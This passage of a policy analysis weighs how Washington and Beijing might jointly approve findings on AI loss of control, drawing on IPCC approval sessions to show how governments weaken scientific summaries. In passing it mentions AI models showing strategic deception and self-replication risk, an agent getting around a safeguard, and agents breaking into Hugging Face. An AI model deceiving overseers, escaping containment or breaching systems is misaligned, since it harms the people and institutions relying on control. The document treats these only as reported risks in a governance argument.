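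According to Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Beijing at first praised He Jiankui's work, then punished him. It later outlawed unauthorized gene editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer credit international pressure for the change. The 2015 statement may have helped, because critics could point to a standard that Chinese scientists had accepted before the scandal. But it did not stop He, and the new rules came only after the twins were born. If two academies agree on an AI finding but no government adopts it, the finding could have the same weakness.

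### Turning findings into government positions

The row-by-row response is meant to prevent this, but it is the part of the design most likely to fail, because a government that disliked the table could miss its deadline. To reduce that risk, both governments could promise in the original agreement to respond and to publish their responses. Officials would also find it harder to explain silence about a finding from their own academy than about one from a foreign panel.

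The Chinese academy's findings would also be more likely than the American academy's to have their own government's support. Because the Party group approves projects and officials receive the results first, Beijing would probably know about an awkward finding long before publication and could keep it out of the table. Beijing would be likely to accept any Chinese finding that did appear. An American committee would be more likely to produce a bold finding, but it could surprise the White House, which might then refuse to sign. The statement would need findings that are both bold and backed by government.

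The table also depends on China publishing enough of its review. The Academy of Engineering's ordinary rules allow a team to send the full report to the leadership and release only an article. If the Americans received only the article, they could compare conclusions but not check how the Chinese committee had reached them. The agreement would have to require each side to publish the evidence for every row and put any secret material in an annex that did not count toward a match.

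### How close the national pictures already are

Scientists in the two countries mostly agree on which dangers exist, which makes two separate reviews more likely to match. China's national AI safety framework of September 2025 covers AI that helps with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI that could copy itself beyond human control, according to Knight and Singer. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), who works at Tsinghua, lists loss of control over advanced systems among the risks that both countries face. He wants them to promote common ways of grading AI risks.

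Members of the Chinese academies have also signed a warning with Western colleagues. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang met Yoshua Bengio and others in London at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). The signatories took a position on timing, which is harder than agreeing on a list. But they had chosen to attend a meeting on AI safety, whereas an academy committee would need to include skeptics.

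In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several. Knight and Singer compare these findings to what leading American developers have observed. Three of the seven areas bear directly on loss of control: deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. The models are now old, but a Chinese committee would have a domestic method for testing newer ones and would not have to rely on American results alone.

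Experts in the two countries agree less as the questions get more specific. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that these experts share "a very general understanding" of harmful uses and countermeasures. MacCarthy and Schonander also argue that Chinese open-source models are riskier than American ones. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which a DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. A Chinese committee might accept the numbers and still object to a finding that singled out Chinese models. But China's own framework warns that open models make misuse easier to spread, so the two reviews could agree on that point if they avoided ranking countries.

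The bigger obstacle may be how each side measures risk. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of language models into high, medium and low, using a scoring method adapted from computer security. Li and colleagues, funded by the Academy of Engineering, include the government's capacity to regulate as one of the three parts of their framework. By that measure, the same AI system could be less risky in a country with stronger regulators. An American committee that considered only the system's capabilities might call it dangerous while a Chinese committee called it manageable, even from identical test results. The academies would have to state in their page of definitions whether "risk" means the danger before or after a government responds.

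## Whether Washington and Beijing would join each venue

A page of shared definitions is useful only if both governments want a shared text. The best guide to what they want is how they have treated existing international assessments, because a vote or a refusal usually has greater consequences for a government than a speech does. A government can also take part in an assessment without endorsing it, as the United States did when its officials commented on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report and then declined to back the finished text.

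### What Washington has turned down

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted yes, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Washington could have abstained, as Ukraine and Tunisia did, so its no vote suggests a firm objection.

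Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on core missions such as peace and security, and to stop trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, but Lovelace treated gathering evidence as a step toward governing AI, so clearer rules of procedure or more American members would not resolve her objection.

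Washington has still taken part in some of the UN's AI work since then. In July it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the Panel presented its report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Strickland spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, and describes the American participation as working-level.

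The US refusal to back the Safety Report is harder to explain, because the UN doesn't run it. The 2025 edition named the US Commerce Department among its supporters, but experts wrote most of that edition while Joe Biden was president. Trump's administration still had a nominee on the advisory panel in July 2025. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public reason.

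American officials may have objected to something in the text or to taking part in such a project at all. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. Washington could sign a page of selected findings if the wording was the problem, but that would not help much if officials objected to international assessments in general.

US officials' public statements point to a general objection to global governance of AI. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

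Trump made a similar point to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, but news reports differ on one word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist regulation". Opposition to "robust" regulation would extend to strict domestic rules, while opposition to "globalist" regulation would leave room for an arrangement between two countries. Kratsios's wording makes "globalist" more likely. Trump also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully.

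### What Washington has accepted

The same administration has been willing to deal with China directly. On November 10 Bessent said the US–China AI Dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected it to cover methods for testing models and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". An assessment of loss of control would need evidence on both subjects.

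Trump was willing to agree with Xi on a rule about human control of military decisions. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said competition over AI would not affect that agreement. But the rule was easy to accept because it didn't require any American company to change a product or delay a release. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

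American officials would ask whether somebody could turn a scientific finding into a guardrail. The UN Panel's finding about training methods would worry them most.

American officials appear to object to groups that somebody else runs and that might produce rules. The UN Panel and the Safety Report both fit that description, at least in their view, but a bilateral group with Bessent as one of its two sponsors does not. The number of countries involved does not seem to deter Washington. Tanner and colleagues write that in June 2026 the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favor of AI-led growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths.

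### What American skeptics fear

After the May summit, Semafor asked US senators about the planned AI talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach.

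Blumenthal's concern applies most to a bilateral expert group, whose members would exchange test results and some of the records behind them. A detailed account of how an agent got around a safeguard could help a rival company build a better agent. Companies have similar worries, and Semafor cites a New York Times report that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. Parallel academy reviews would reveal less than a bilateral group would, and signing sentences taken from a published report would reveal almost nothing.

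Other skeptics worry that China could use the talks to slow American companies. Bessent himself said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, according to The Daily Signal. If both governments signed a finding that nobody could reliably control the most capable agents, regulators might use it to hold back the strongest models, most of which are American. The worry has some merit, since a delay hurts the leader more than the follower. But Washington could strike out a sentence it thought one-sided.

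### What Beijing has supported

China has accepted both international assessments. It voted to appoint the UN Panel even though the founding resolution gave governments less influence than China and the Group of 77 had asked for. It nominated Yi Zeng to the Safety Report's advisory panel and backed the 2026 edition when the United States did not.

Beijing seems to have used the Safety Report in practice as well. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a private discussion, which Brookings helped convene, said in July that the report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. This claim is secondhand, and the participants are anonymous. If they are right, Chinese officials already sort AI risks into categories written by an international group of scientists, and would have trouble dismissing the whole report as foreign. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are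 cautiously optimistic* notes that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations also cited the report in its May essay on relations with Washington.

Xi has spoken about loss of control several times this year. In Shanghai on July 17, he said people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. The memo includes only statements that show China willing to cooperate. Still, Chinese officials have to take a speech by Xi more seriously than an article by a professor.

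Xi told Trump at the White House on September 24 that humans must keep control of AI, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). He repeated this in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), although the Chinese account of that meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

Xi set a goal in these statements, but he has not committed himself to anything like an assessment, which would report how far people are from reaching that goal, including with Chinese models. Yi Zeng was blunter in April, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders. He said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, but he was speaking for himself. The participants in the July discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously without evidence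 of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work.

### The UN and Shanghai

Chinese officials have said for years that they want AI governance to run through the UN. In October 2023 the foreign ministry supported talks within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang offered in January 2025 to help write "robust rules" within the same framework. One practical reason for this preference is that Beijing often negotiates alongside the Group of 77 at the UN, whereas in a bilateral group it would face the Americans alone.

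China is also building its own organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. No Western country has signed, and few African countries have. Some participants in the July discussion thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. It could not produce a US-approved assessment without American members, and Washington has shown no interest in joining. But if talks with the United States collapsed, China could commission an assessment through the organization and get many of its partners to sign it.

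The Shanghai organization also gives Beijing a reason to avoid appearing to form an exclusive group with Washington. Cai Cuihong argues that a few technological powers must not run AI governance alone and that it must include the Global South. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed taking the US–China position on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, and then to the UN.

Chinese delegates could ask for the same treatment of a bilateral assessment, in which the two governments would first approve the findings and then present them at the UN in New York. Washington might well refuse, because this is the kind of drift toward global governance that Kratsios warned about. The two sides could agree in advance that either government may publish the signed text and show it to anyone, but neither has to support a UN resolution about it.

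### What Beijing would probably refuse

Although Cai warned about risk assessments that Washington defines alone, she would welcome exchanges of incident reports and of methods for evaluating and red-teaming models (attacking them to find their weaknesses), as long as both countries contributed. Chinese officials who shared her view would therefore object if the American side had already chosen the questions, the definitions and the threshold for serious danger, but not to American evidence as such.

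She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Chinese delegates who agreed with her might still accept the UN Panel's warning about open models if the text also described the risks of closed ones.

In May, Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow projects, including talks on terminology and risk frameworks, and "joint or parallel scenario exercises". This is some evidence that Chinese specialists would consider matched studies, although scenario exercises involve officials rehearsing a crisis rather than scientists assessing evidence, as in an academy review. These analysts help shape the domestic debate but do not speak for the Chinese government, and its negotiators could be stricter or more flexible.

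Other Chinese commentators have doubted Washington's motives from the start. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before Xi's September visit, state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did less than two months after the visit.

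### The November chip rule

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on advanced AI chips. American controls already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, and the new rule is aimed at companies that rent computing power abroad instead. It restricts exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China (ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Sales to third-party data centers will therefore face much more scrutiny (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high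 risk of diversion to China.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted but also asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

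Xi went ahead with the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Bessent says Xi also agreed to the rule on military decisions. One new chip rule was therefore not enough to make Beijing abandon AI talks, though a later one might be.

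Export controls could affect Beijing's willingness to sign a joint assessment more than its willingness to meet. American officials could cite a joint finding about uncontrollable agents as a reason to restrict the chips that companies use to train and run them. A Chinese delegate who had approved the finding would have helped Washington make its case. Beijing might ask for a sentence saying the findings do not justify export controls. The scientists could reasonably refuse to write it, because it is a statement about policy, but the two governments could put it in a cover letter.

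The chip rule could also lead China to withhold its signature in the hope of getting better chips, even if the dialogue excluded export controls, as MacCarthy and Schonander propose. Bessent said after the summit that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy with a license, because they were trying to build their own. He had an interest in playing down China's demand, but if he is right, Washington could not get China to sign by offering H200s.

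The Commerce Department, led by Howard Lutnick, enforces the chip controls and houses CAISI, whose testers a bilateral group would need. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed over chip sales in November, though Bessent later said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. Beijing might reasonably want both men to sign the group's mandate, because otherwise Treasury could promise test results that Commerce declined to supply.

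The tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi may extend it in Miami. If they don't, China could retaliate in several areas at once, and an expert group on AI would be one of the easiest things to suspend.

### What to call the technology

On September 26, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the White House claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that China "respects their choice of the term", which neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. In November, the ministry's record of the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" in reporting what Trump had said, according to EconoTimes.

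Beijing has chosen not to dispute the word "superintelligence", but the word could still cause trouble in a scientific text. Researchers generally use it for a future system far more capable than any human, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If the draft finding were "nobody has a reliable way to control superintelligence", a Chinese scientist might read it as a warning about the future and sign it without much worry, but an American official who followed the administration's usage would be signing a statement about every AI system in use today.

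Trump and Xi have not settled on a definition of superintelligence. Trump said in Shenzhen that they had discussed it without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The order Trump signed on September 29 told federal agencies to use the new term in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define it legally, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An American definition would help only if Chinese scientists could accept it, and Cai's objection to frameworks written in Washington would apply to it.

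The order complicates any plan to copy findings word for word. The UN Panel and the Safety Report both write "AI", so an American official who signed their sentences unchanged would be using the term that the administration wants to retire. A short note could fix this by stating that "AI" in the quoted findings means what American documents call "super intelligence". A bilateral group could avoid the term, and do better science, by naming particular kinds of system, such as agents that can run programs and use the internet without a person approving each step.

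### What the new Congress could do

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump's administration will still cast America's vote at the UN and decide whether to sign a text with China. Congress could call officials to explain why they declined to back the Safety Report. It could also limit spending on exchanges with Chinese institutions or ask for regular reports on what American testers had shared. Blumenthal and Kim, both Democrats, disagree about the talks, so a Democratic majority does not clearly favor holding them.

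Congress has the most influence over the academy reviews, because it can order a study. Trump would have to sign the legislation or Congress would have to override his veto, but members could add the study to a large bill that he wanted for other reasons. The National Academies could then begin an American review even if the White House had no interest in one. The White House would still decide whether to approve any findings that matched China's.

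The table below gives likely answers as of early December 2026. It assumes that the UN Panel and the Safety Report have added one of the approval steps described earlier.

| Venue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral expert group | Would probably take part, and might sign a few narrow findings. Trump has already agreed to AI talks with China and to a rule on military decisions. Evidence of technology theft, or spending limits from the new Congress, could end its interest. | Would probably take part, and would probably sign if its scientists helped choose the questions. Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen summit despite the chip rule. More chip controls or a collapse of the tariff truce could change this. |
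| UN Panel | Very unlikely to take part in an approval process or to sign. It voted against appointing the members. Hearings in the new Congress might soften its tone, but a real change probably has to wait for another president. | Would probably take part and sign general findings on human control. It voted for the Panel and wanted governments to have a larger role. A finding that singled out open models could make it hold back. |
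| International AI Safety Report | Unlikely to join approval by all the nominating countries, but might sign a short page with China. It commented on the 2026 drafts and then declined to back the report. Pressure from the new Congress, or a page that Bessent could present as his own, might help. | Would probably take part, and might sign selected findings. It nominated an expert and backed the 2026 edition. Its answer could depend on what a third edition says about Chinese models. |
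| Parallel academy reviews | Might take part, but its signature is hard to predict. The National Academies have studied AI and cybersecurity, but nobody in government has publicly asked them about loss of control. An order from the new Congress could start a study without guaranteeing approval. | Might take part, and would probably sign whatever its own academy published. The Academy of Engineering already funds work on guardrails for large models. A demand to publish all the evidence could put it off. |

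## Whether government approval weakens the findings

Governments usually want to change a scientific text before they approve it. Critics fear that American and Chinese officials would water down a clear warning from scientists about loss of control until neither side objected to it. Nobody has tried this kind of approval with AI, so the best evidence comes from the IPCC, whose member governments have approved summaries of climate science since 1990. Researchers have compared drafts of these summaries with the final texts, and reporters have sat in on many of the approval sessions.

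### How an approval session works

The scientists write the long report first, then draft a summary of about 30 pages and send it to governments for written comments. After revising it, they bring it to a session that lasts about five days. According to *The Politics of Approval*, delegates often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session. The scientists who chair the session have a reason to delay sending it, because delegations with more time arrive with better-prepared objections.

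Staff project the draft on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion. An author explains the evidence, and delegates request changes, such as a different verb or an extra example. The authors then check each change against the chapters and can reject wording that the evidence does not support. Their formal position is weaker, because the procedures of the IPCC (2013) call only for consultation with the lead authors to make sure that the summary matches the report.

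If a disagreement drags on, a few delegates and authors form a huddle to try out new wording. Bigger disputes go to a contact group, a smaller meeting with its own chairs. Either way, the disputed sentence comes back to the full session, which approves it if nobody objects. If governments can't reach consensus, a delegation can ask to have its view put on record, but sometimes the disputed text is dropped.

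The process worked well at a session in Berlin in April 2014. Delegates were discussing how much each part of the economy had added to the growth in emissions, and a small group proposed a sentence with four percentages. India asked why they did not add up to 100. The authors explained that the rest came from farming and land use, which they had left out because the figures were too uncertain. Switzerland asked for a confidence level on each statement, and the session approved the text. This account comes from *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) by IISD, an institute whose reporters attend such meetings.

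### What delegates cut in Berlin

The same session is also the best-known case of governments removing findings. The authors had sorted countries into four income groups to show how emissions were changing. Emissions had begun to level off in rich countries but had risen quickly in upper-middle-income countries, including China. Governments were preparing to negotiate the Paris climate agreement, and some expected the comparison to affect who would have to cut emissions.

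A contact group argued about the income groups over three days. The authors said that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Opponents replied that a country's income at one moment left out its history, and that categories borrowed from the World Bank did not belong in a climate report. On the last day the authors offered to keep roughly the same groups but drop the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote, and several countries refused that too.

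On the Friday evening the delegates agreed to cut three figures and part of a fourth. They could not agree on the accompanying text either, so they cut two paragraphs and part of another. Then they argued about whether the summary should still refer to the chapters that contained the missing material. The United States, Norway and France wanted to keep the references, while China, India and Saudi Arabia wanted no trace of the deleted text. Two references to the chapters were also cut.

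A much smaller cut that week is more relevant to AI risk. The draft gave a range for future warming and added that higher temperatures "cannot be excluded". China proposed deleting that clause, and the other delegations agreed. The clause described an outcome that scientists thought unlikely but could not rule out, as many warnings about loss of control over AI do.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's senior authors, complained within days that governments had insisted on changes for purely political reasons. David Victor, another author, wrote that "a small number of countries can block findings" that many scientists consider robust. Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the session, replied that the summary was still scientifically credible because authors had kept it consistent with the full report. Pidcock (2014) collected these reactions in *IPCC authors discuss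 how science meets politics* and noted that the full report still contained the deleted material, unchanged. Edenhofer and Victor were both right, since every remaining sentence matched the evidence but a minister who read only the summary would not have learned where emissions were growing fastest.

Governments do not always succeed in changing the findings. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to qualify the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept the phrase. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to the carbon budget, which links warming to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. According to *Changing climate change*, the chapter's authors had heard rumors of the opposition and prepared backing for each sentence. The carbon budget was reportedly the last item the delegates approved.

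### Why most summaries get longer

The text on the carbon budget grew from 145 words to 275 in that process. Lengthening is much more common than cutting. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the draft that governments received with the final text for eight summaries, from the assessments completed in 2007 and 2014, and found that all eight grew, by between 17% and 53%.

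Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 revisions to one of the eight summaries, the 2014 one on the impacts of climate change. The authors made 598 of these before the approval session, in response to written comments, most often to make the text clearer or more rigorous. Delegates and authors made the other 288 during the session, where they paid more attention to policy relevance, extra examples and matters of emphasis. Changing how heavily a statement was qualified accounted for only about 6% of the reasons the researchers assigned to the session revisions.

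Judging by these numbers, hedging seems to be a small part of what happens during approval. But Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the group that produced this summary and has called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Someone who disliked the process might have classified some of the changes in emphasis as hedges.

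Total word counts can also hide what delegates removed. The text of the Berlin summary grew by 27% even though delegates cut the income figures, because they added about three words for every one they deleted. The summary's section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Mach and colleagues note that politically sensitive subjects were the exception to the general growth.

Added words can weaken a finding too. At the 2022 session on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia tried at least seven times to insert "unabated" into sentences about reducing them. A call to cut unabated emissions would still allow burning fossil fuels if the carbon is captured. The session's summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and *The Politics of Approval* suggests that some governments may have wanted a longer text because fewer people would use it.

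### Who gets comments accepted

In a newer study, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) analyzed 3,646 written comments on the same 2022 summary. Of these, 31% led to a change in the text and 8% led to a deletion. The rates for American comments were higher, at 37% and 12%.

Many of these changes were improvements. For example, the United States asked why solar and wind power had similar capacity but different shares of the electricity market, and the authors rewrote a caption to explain the difference. Crippa and Bayer counted any change that addressed a comment, so the 31% measures how often governments affected the text, whether or not they weakened it.

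Crippa and Bayer's main finding is that IPCC authors were more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they worked. Authors employed by governments did not seem to favor their own government's comments, which makes direct orders an unlikely explanation. The researchers instead suspect career incentives, such as appointments and research money. The evidence for favoritism is mixed, though, because nationality made no difference in a survey that asked 225 IPCC authors to judge comments and randomly varied the commenting government. Crippa and Bayer think this is because each author in the survey decided alone and could not cite the underlying report as justification.

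If they are right about the incentive, it would matter more in a smaller assessment. In the IPCC, an American comment might go to a team of 24 authors, four of whom work in the United States. In a bilateral AI group, half the authors would work in each country and depend on its government for future grants and appointments.

### Delaying the report instead of editing it

IPCC governments disagree about when to publish the next assessment. Most want all three parts to come out before a UN review of climate action ends in late 2028. In March 2026, a group including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia argued for a longer schedule to give developing countries time to review the drafts, according to Carbon Brief. Supporters of the slower schedule say that fitting the reports to the UN's calendar would politicize the science (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

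In October, talks on the timetable failed for the sixth time running. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the meeting a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). An online session ended on December 4 with a budget for 2027 but no agreed timetable, and governments will discuss the timetable again in Singapore in March. The IPCC welcomed the result in a press release, but Robert Vautard, a senior IPCC scientist, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

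A government that cannot remove a finding may still be able to delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform. It could also stay away from the meeting. The United States pulled out of the IPCC's session in Hangzhou, China, days before it began, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. The IPCC has 195 members, so the session went ahead anyway, but a meeting of two governments would not go ahead if one of them withdrew.

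### From 195 governments to two

It seems obvious that two governments would weaken a text less than 195 would, and a simple model supports this. Suppose that each of *n* governments independently has the same probability *p* of blocking a given sentence, and that a single objection is enough. The sentence then survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If two governments each independently block one sentence in five, the chance that both approve a given sentence is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If 195 governments each block only one in a hundred, the chance that all of them approve it is 0.99^195, or about 14%. Two governments would each have to block about 62% of sentences for the chance to fall that low.

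The model doesn't match the IPCC's record. If only 14% of sentences survived, the IPCC's summaries would shrink to a few pages, but they grow. One reason is that most objections lead to new wording rather than deletion. Another is that most members stay quiet. *The Politics of Approval* identifies about 30 governments as the core participants in recent sessions, and with 30 governments at *p* = 0.01, the model gives a survival probability of 0.74.

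The model is probably too optimistic for the United States and China. Most IPCC members have little at stake in most sentences, but almost every sentence about advanced AI concerns American or Chinese companies. An estimate that each government would block one sentence in five may be fair for a whole summary but much too low for the passages on loss of control. If each government independently blocked six in ten sentences in those passages, only 16% would survive.

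The two governments' objections would also be linked. If each objected to a fifth of the sentences, 80% would survive with complete overlap and 60% with none. More text would survive with complete overlap, but the missing fifth would consist of findings that neither government wanted the public to read, such as a finding that the usual way of training agents is unsafe. With no third country in the room, only the authors would defend those findings. By contrast, Mexico and New Zealand were among the countries that objected in Berlin to removing the income figures, though they could not prevent it, and small Caribbean states often spoke up for the authors in the 2021 and 2022 sessions.

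The two governments can also bargain over their objections. Suppose each objects to 20 of 100 sentences, with no overlap, so that 60 survive. If each withdrew half its objections in exchange for the other doing the same, 80 would survive. But a government might also object to a sentence it doesn't mind, so that it can trade the objection for a concession elsewhere, perhaps on chips or tariffs. The IPCC's record is a poor guide to which effect is more likely here, because the United States and China together made only about 12% of the recorded interventions in its latest round of sessions.

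### One finding, four ways to weaken it

The UN Panel found in its July report that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". The table gives invented examples of how delegates could change that wording.

| Change | What the signed summary would contain | What a minister would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge it | "Existing methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems may not be fully reliable in all circumstances." | Whether the methods usually work. The same could be said of seat belts. |
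| Make it conditional | "Where developers neglect basic cybersecurity, they may be unable to retain control over highly autonomous AI systems." | Whether careful developers have the same problem. |
| Move it to an annex | "Annex C discusses methods of control." | Anything, unless the minister turns to Annex C. |
| Delete it | Nothing on the subject. | That the scientists had reached a conclusion. |

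The conditional version is the most dangerous of the four because it is true. People did overlook basic security practices before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the authors could not call the sentence unsupported. Both governments could sign it because it blames a careless company. But a minister reading it would conclude that better security solves the problem, when the Panel warned that better security might help only for a while.

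Delegates could also improve the sentence by asking what "highly autonomous" means and what standard of reliability the authors had in mind. The authors might then propose: "As of December 2026, no published method reliably keeps AI agents with internet access inside their test environments." This example is also invented, and it covers much less than the original, but a reader could check it because a single method that worked in repeated tests would prove it wrong. The hedged version in the table is suspect because no test result could ever disprove it.

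### Safeguards

Publishing the scientists' full report before the approval session would offer the best protection against deletions, because anyone could compare it with the approved summary. An AI assessment should also keep its chapters unchanged after the session, whereas the IPCC lets authors edit them to match the summary. Early publication would give officials more time to prepare objections, which IPCC chairs try to avoid, but the added protection would justify this. It would be less help to the many people who read only the summary.

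A veto for the authors would stop a delegate from inserting a false statement, such as "people can reliably control current agents" if the evidence showed otherwise. It would not have prevented the removal of the Berlin figures, because leaving something out does not make the remaining sentences false. The authors would also need the right to declare that an omission had made the summary misleading, and to publish that opinion alongside it.

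Publishing the drafts and comments lets readers see who asked for what. The IPCC posts its drafts, the written comments and the authors' replies once a report is final, and studies like Crippa and Bayer's depend on such records. But these records cover only what governments put in writing. IISD's account of the Berlin contact group describes the arguments of "a number of developing countries" without naming them. A two-government session could keep a public list of every change to the summary and which side proposed it. Delegates might then bargain outside the session, but they would still have to propose the result in it.

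Recording dissent protects a finding only if the disputed sentence stays in the summary with the objection printed beside it. At the IPCC's Berlin session, recorded dissent mainly helped the objectors. After the session cut the income figures from the summary, thirteen delegations, including India and Saudi Arabia, also recorded reservations about the income groups in the full report. According to the IPCC's record, the Saudi delegate asked at the next meeting that anyone presenting that material mention the reservations.

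A deadline can help or hurt, depending on what happens to disputed text when time runs out. In Berlin, disputed text was removed, so the countries that disliked the figures could just wait. If the scientists' sentence instead stayed in, with the objection beside it, the objecting government would have a reason to negotiate before the deadline. This rule would probably protect the findings more than any other single rule. The US and China might resist it, but either could still refuse to sign the whole summary, which would be much more visible than a missing sentence.

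None of these protections would do much to stop the conditional sentence about careless developers. To catch it, the authors would have to notice during the session that the sentence, though true, had replaced a more important one, and be willing to say so in front of the officials who appointed them.

### Which venue is most exposed

The UN Panel's findings would be the least exposed to government pressure if the two governments only quoted them in a joint statement, because the Panel writes its reports independently and anyone could see which findings the officials had left out. Companies may have more influence on the Panel than governments do. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms.

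The International AI Safety Report ranks a close second if Washington and Beijing sign a short page of findings without changing them. Its text is slightly more open to government influence than the first-ranked venue's because experts nominated by governments comment on the drafts, although the chair makes the final decisions. Both venues would drop to near the bottom if they required all their member countries to approve the summary line by line, since delegates could then rewrite it.

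Parallel academy reviews rank third. Each government could accept or reject a matched finding but not reword it. However, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's Party group could keep an awkward finding out of the review before any foreigner saw it, and safeguards in the approval session could not restore a finding left out of the draft. The American review would be much better protected, but that would not help a finding excluded from the Chinese review, because a matched finding must appear in both.

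Government approval is most likely to weaken the findings of a bilateral expert group. The two governments would choose the authors, set the questions and edit the summary, and if they softened findings they disliked, readers might have no independent text to compare with the summary. The group could reduce this risk considerably by publishing its full report before the governments edit the summary, and by keeping sentences that are still disputed at the deadline. Washington and Beijing are more likely to join this venue than any of the others, but those rules would make them less likely to join.

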